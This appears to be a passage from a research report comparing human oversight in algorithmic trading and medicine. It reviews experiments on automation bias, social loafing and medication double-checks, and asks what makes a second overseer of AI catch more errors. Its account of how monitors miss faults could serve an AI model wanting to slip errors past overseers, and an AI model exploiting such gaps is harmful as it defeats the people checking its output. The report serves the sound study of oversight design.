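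In Baum and Laux's terms, the two monitors are switches, because orders go out unless somebody stops them. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification makes both people gates, who must approve before anything happens. That would be impossible with 1,500 trades a second, but the trading rules do use gates for rare exceptions. If an automatic control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

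The trading rule is stricter about who oversees a system than the AI Act is for high-risk systems. Yet the AI Act doesn't currently class trading algorithms that use AI as high-risk, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators. An investment firm must provide an independent monitor for an algorithm that buys shares, while a hospital will be free to let a radiologist oversee her own AI tool.

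### What counts as independent

Under Article 16, a risk control function is independent if it is "not hierarchically dependent on the trader" and can challenge the trader when necessary. The monitor can work for the firm or for an outside company.

The first half of this test is easy to apply, since an inspector can read an organisation chart. It would also rule out some familiar arrangements in other fields, such as a first officer monitoring a captain, who is in command, or a junior radiologist checking readings by the head of her department. But passing the test doesn't make someone a good monitor. The instructor on Asiana flight 214 outranked the trainee he was watching and still missed the fault.

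The test also leaves out some important influences. A risk manager could pass it even if her bonus depends on the firm's trading profits, so that she would lose money by stopping a profitable algorithm. She could also pass it while using the same software as the trader, so the same error could mislead them both.

Article 1 requires firms to separate the tasks of trading desks from those of risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. This makes it hard for a firm to argue that it meets the test if the monitor reports to the trader's boss.

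The second half of the test, the ability to challenge, is harder to check from outside. The European Commission's regulation requires risk and compliance staff to know enough about algorithmic trading, to be able to follow up automatic alerts, and to have the authority to challenge the people responsible for an algorithm. A monitor with a perfect reporting line but little technical knowledge could easily accept a trader's confident explanation.

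### What supervisors found

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found this weakness at some firms. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms under the British version of the regulation. The FCA read their self-assessments, requested data and met some of them to discuss particular areas.

Most firms understood their obligations well, and all had adequate controls to check orders before sending them. In some firms, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and seriously challenged the people who developed the algorithms. In others, they knew too little about algorithmic trading to do this well. Some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls that check orders and trades. Some also relied on a few employees to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse, which put those employees under heavy pressure.

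The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that the FCA also used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they carried out improvements. The FCA's published findings don't cover the two live monitors separately. They are good evidence that a firm can have the required departments without the required expertise, but they don't show how often an independent monitor catches something the trader missed.

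After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, EU regulators carried out a joint review in 2024 of the controls that firms apply before sending an order. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but practices often differed and were "not always robust".

ESMA's non-binding briefing distinguishes between soft blocks, which warn the trader but let him proceed, and hard blocks, which he may not override. Changing a hard block should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Even with a colleague's consent, the trader should not override one without a thorough review of the limit first. Soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading live, particularly if one is triggered repeatedly, so the trader can't quietly dismiss a series of warnings.

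Under the briefing, firms should also add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order. SMARS did not make this comparison on the day Knight lost its money.

### How far the trading rule suits medicine

A hospital could also use a second monitor with a separate reporting line, but it would lack several advantages that trading firms have.

A trading firm can cancel thousands of orders at once. A hospital can switch off an AI tool just as quickly, but it then has to find the scans the tool has already affected and have someone reread them. Stopping is also less harmful in trading. If a risk monitor halts an algorithm by mistake, the firm may lose some profit, whereas a patient whose insulin pump stops needs another source of insulin within hours. Stopping an algorithm can still put others at risk, and the regulation requires firms to be able to shut one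 down without creating disorder in the market.

Trading firms also find out quickly whether something has gone wrong. The regulation requires them to be able to calculate their exposure in real time, and they can value it immediately from share prices. A radiologist who misses a small bleed, however, may not learn of it until the patient returns with worse symptoms. A hospital monitor can't set an alarm for missed bleeds because nobody knows at the time how many there have been.

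The largest difference between trading and medicine is what the second person needs to know. A risk monitor can see that a position is 50 times its limit without knowing why the trader wanted the shares. A monitor who has to decide whether an AI misread a head CT must examine the scan, which takes a second radiologist about as long as it took the first. One risk monitor can therefore cover many algorithms, but having a second radiologist check every scan roughly doubles the work.

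A closer medical equivalent would be someone who watches the tool's overall behaviour. Suppose an AI tool normally marks 8% of head CTs as suspicious, but only 2% after a software update. A safety officer who can't read a scan could notice the drop within a day or so and suspend the tool, as long as she doesn't report to the head of radiology. She would catch a fault that affects many patients at once, like the one in SMARS, but not a single missed bleed on a day when the tool marked its usual 8%.

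## Experiments on whether a second person catches more errors

Before paying for a second radiologist, a hospital needs to know how many errors she would catch that the first one missed. Psychologists have studied this question for more than 25 years, in experiments with flight simulations, a simulated chemical plant and nurses preparing medicines. Pairs usually caught fewer extra errors than simple arithmetic predicts, and sometimes caught no more than one person working alone.

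### What two checkers should catch

In a hypothetical example, one checker catches 80 of every 100 errors and misses 20. If a second checker is just as good and her mistakes are unrelated to his, she catches 16 of those 20, and 4 errors get past both. If she skips half of her checks because she knows he has already looked, she examines only 10 of the 20 errors he missed. She is as skilled as before, but she catches 8 errors instead of 16, so 12 get past both.

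The first checker may also relax, knowing that someone else will check the work again. If each person's catch rate falls from 80% to about 55%, the pair misses 45% of 45%, or about 20 errors in 100. One attentive person would miss about the same number, but the hospital is paying two people.

Even two diligent people do worse than the simple calculation predicts if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose neither person can catch 10 of the 100 errors with the information and training they have, for example because both read the same wrong label. Each still catches 80 of the other 90. Together they miss those 10 and about 1 of the rest, so about 11 errors get through instead of 4. Trying harder would hardly help. In general, the share of errors that two equally good checkers both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of that rate across errors. With an average miss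 rate of 20%, that share is 4% only if every error is equally hard to catch.

Engineers have the same problem with machines. *Reasoning about the Reliability* warns that if two software channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers can't claim that both will fail together only once in a million. Experiments have shown that even deliberately different programs may not fail independently. The Asiana pilots' shared misunderstanding of the autothrottle was a human example of this lack of independence.

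Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that people also know about each other. A backup pump runs just as hard when there is another pump, but a person with a colleague may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. They cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews do worse.

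### Crews with a faulty warning system

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka and colleagues published the experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The student acting as pilot used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and responding to points on a map. An automated aid announced when something needed a response. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

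In pairs, the pilot and co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring, but only the pilot used the buttons. The co-pilot was also given 75 multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties.

During the four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If individuals missed about 31% of the unannounced events, pairs whose members missed events independently should have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events instead of 1.85. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage that large, although it could have missed a small one.

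Skitka also tested simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they had to verify. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. There were signs of a similar difficulty in the mammogram experiments with cancers that the AI did not mark.

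The co-pilot's multiplication problems took attention away from the gauges. A standalone supervisor with no other duties would not have that distraction, so this result is limited evidence about how one would perform.

NASA researchers ran a companion study with professional pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and others published in 2001. These crews also showed automation bias. But according to Skitka, the simulation did not test pilots working alone, so it is stronger evidence that crews make these errors than evidence that a second pilot doesn't help.

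### Pairs who share the monitoring

Skitka's experiment did not measure how often each person checked the aid, so it couldn't show why the crews did no better. Cymek and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, recorded every check. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three jobs in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One was to monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings.

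Some participants worked alone. The others were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's performance would count. A wall separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

Over 48 minutes the system made 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, or 78%, while people with a partner checked 85, or 59%. At least one partner checked 125, or 87%, but the difference between pairs and people working alone could be due to chance.

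If both partners had kept checking 78% of the diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 95%. Two people who each check 59% independently would cover 83%, close to what the pairs managed. The shortfall therefore came from people checking less, not from partners skipping the same diagnoses.

The gap also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner slightly less. Two partners together did clearly more checking than one person alone for only about the first eight minutes. The experiment measured how much people checked but not how many faults they found, because the automation never made a mistake.

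*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that did measure fault detection. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals. In the invented example, a 25% drop would reduce the share of errors each checker catches from 80% to 60%. Even if the two checkers' misses were independent, together they would miss 16 errors in 100, not many fewer than the 20 that one attentive person misses.

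In the same experiments, partners who expected feedback on their own performance each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and these pairs found more failures than individuals did. A hospital could give such feedback only if it recorded what each person found before the two agreed.

Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough, at least for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with pilots in simulated flights, and it made no significant difference. The pilots who personally felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but perhaps conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

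### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals have long used second checks for medicines, often by a second nurse. She checks a colleague's work rather than an AI's, but the question of independence is the same. In an independent check, she works out the dose from the original order and compares it with what is in the syringe. If the first nurse tells her the dose beforehand, the check is primed, because she already knows which dose to expect.

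Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks but only about 1% were fully independent, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. The researchers observed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and had a detailed policy on how to do one. Nurses checked 36 of those doses independently and 3,296 after priming.

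The required double-checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. They counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

When double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses they did not. Less experienced nurses were more likely to request these checks, so they may have been seeking help when they were unsure. A check requested for that reason could well be more useful than one required for every dose. But the checks were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the doses or nurses may explain the result.

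Simulations can compare single and double checking more fairly. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checking increased the detection of planted errors. Still, only 7 of the 21 pairs who had to double-check caught a dose wrongly calculated for the patient's weight, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group.

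A larger simulation, published in March 2026, tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order, during two-hour sessions. The sessions included 640 opportunities to catch an error. Single checks caught 66.3% of errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, but the results differed greatly between experienced and newer nurses.

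The table compares these results, and those from the chemical plant, with what two independent people would miss if all errors were equally hard to catch:

| Group | One person missed | Two independent people would miss | Two people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant (diagnoses left unchecked) | 22% | 5% | 13% |
| All nurses | 34% | 11% | 22% |
| Nurses with five or more years' experience | 37% | 14% | 18% |
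| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 27% | 7% | 33% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the benefit expected from the arithmetic. Experienced nurses got most of it. Newer nurses did not improve with double-checking. They missed more errors, but the increase could be due to chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which looks like social loafing. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

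Social loafing may not be the whole explanation, because a new nurse can also defer to a more experienced one. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* acknowledges that in one good-quality study, experienced nurses talked inexperienced colleagues out of acting on a suspected error. The scripted nurse in the intensive care simulation had a similar effect on two junior doctors. A second person can therefore stop the first from acting on an error the first had caught, which the simple arithmetic doesn't account for.

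Researchers disagree about how to interpret the older studies. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 of them and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only one of the three good-quality studies found a significant association, and none of the 13 measured whether fewer patients came to harm. PSQH counters that all seven studies that tested for an association found fewer errors with double-checking. That would be a reason to expect some benefit, although several of the studies had weak methods.

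The benefit may still be too small to justify the time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At those rates, nurses would need to double-check about 1,160 medicines to avoid one error. That could be worthwhile for chemotherapy, where an error can kill, but probably not for vitamin tablets.

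### Supervising work done with AI

Someone who supervises AI-assisted work often sees a summary rather than the original evidence. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), asked participants to manage two AI agents after an imaginary storm. One agent suggested where to put food and the other where to put a generator. Each also gave the manager a condensed map that combined flooding with no-go areas, so the manager didn't have to work through the raw information.

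In one version of the experiment, the two agents processed the information differently, so their condensed maps conflicted and one of them was wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. In the other version, their maps always matched, but both were wrong in 6 tasks. A manager who compared two matching maps could easily have taken the agreement as confirmation, even when both contained the same mistake.

Participants who learned beforehand how the agents' maps could be inconsistent made better decisions over time, without working more slowly or reporting a heavier workload. They also accepted more of the AI's suggestions without becoming biased towards it. Participants without this explanation were more vigilant. A supervisor who knows how a system fails can apparently direct her checking better than one who is suspicious of everything. But the participants supervised only software, and their results may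 not apply to someone supervising a colleague who uses AI.

A supervisor who reviews a colleague's work with an AI system may receive an answer that has already misled the colleague. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes stress tests of people working with strong, mediocre and poor AI. In these tests, experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

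Suppose an AI tool misses a small bleed and a junior radiologist agrees that the scan is clear. If his opinion came mostly from the AI, the supervisor who reads "AI negative, no bleed seen" has only one independent opinion, not two. She would do better to look at the scan before reading the report, because seeing an AI's decision early makes people more likely to agree with it (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

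A written justification from the AI could make oversight worse. Léonard Boussioux, a researcher interviewed in UW Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, says that AI-generated explanations made people significantly more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. A supervisor who reads only a fluent explanation may therefore become more confident without checking anything.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring in which a slightly weaker AI can sometimes improve a team's performance if it is trained on information independent of what the person already sees. Otherwise the person may count the same evidence twice. By the same reasoning, a second overseer might add more by checking the patient's earlier scans than by rereading the same AI report.

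Bastani and Cachon, whose work appears in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, argue that organisations may have to pay people more to oversee an AI system properly as it becomes more reliable. Suppose each check takes effort that an overseer values at $1, and she earns a bonus only when she catches a fault. The bonus must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile if the AI fails once in 100 outputs, and at least $10,000 if it fails once in 10,000. A second overseer needs an even larger bonus, because the first will already have caught many of the faults.

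Planting known errors would reduce this problem, because an overseer would more often have an error to find and would get feedback on her performance. In a hospital, someone would have to make sure every planted error was removed before it could affect a patient.

### Doing the work or waiting for the alarm

Some of the strongest evidence for keeping people actively involved comes from another experiment in Skitka's NASA report. Eighty students flew the same kind of simulated flights alone, half with the automated aid and half without. The aid again failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The gauges and map gave both groups the same information, but students without the aid had to keep looking at them.

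The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Its help with the many events it announced correctly outweighed the few it missed. But the higher average would matter little if one of those missed events could kill someone.

The experiment compared people who looked for problems themselves with people who could wait for an announcement. Both groups were busy operating the simulated aircraft, so it did not test an operator against a passive supervisor. Even a busy operator who relies on AI alerts resembles the people who could wait, while a separate overseer who examines each case before seeing the AI's answer resembles those who looked for problems themselves.

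The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. Active involvement helps an overseer only if the work makes her examine the evidence that would reveal a fault. Reading the scan makes a radiologist examine that evidence, but taking notes on a tablet did not make Uber's safety driver do so.

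### From simulators to real workplaces

Most of the crew and pair experiments used students, who had little training and nothing serious to lose. Professionals make the same errors, though. The World Economic Forum cites simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was available. However, social loafing appeared mainly among newer nurses in the 2026 nursing trial, so experiments with students may exaggerate how much experienced colleagues reduce their effort when they work together.

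Simulations can also overstate how useful a second person is. Nurses in the trial checked independently as part of an experiment, whereas nurses on the Sydney wards almost never did, although hospital policy required it. A hospital that introduced independent checks might well get primed checks instead, with no measurable benefit. The experiments also lasted hours at most, so they can't show what happens after two people have worked together for years.

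A second person seems most likely to help when she is experienced, works from the original evidence before seeing anyone else's answer, and expects someone to assess her own results. Experiments support each of these conditions, but none has tested them together in people overseeing AI. If she has the same information as the first person, knows his answer and gets credit only for the team's result, she could easily add cost while catching few additional errors.

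None of these experiments compared how many errors from the same AI system got through when its users oversaw it and when separate overseers did. Research on people working with AI mostly addresses other questions. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), the largest group of studies (18, or 34%) paired one person with one AI assistant and left the final decision to the person. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a delivery drone, but varied how many responses they could choose from, not who oversaw it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that empirical work often examines human-AI interaction in general, typically in short laboratory studies.

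A useful trial would plant the same AI errors in every group. In one group, the operator would also oversee the AI. In another, a colleague would examine each case before seeing the operator's or the AI's answer. In a third, a single operator would get as much extra time as the colleague's check takes. Without this third group, researchers couldn't tell whether the second person helped because she was independent or because the case got more attention.
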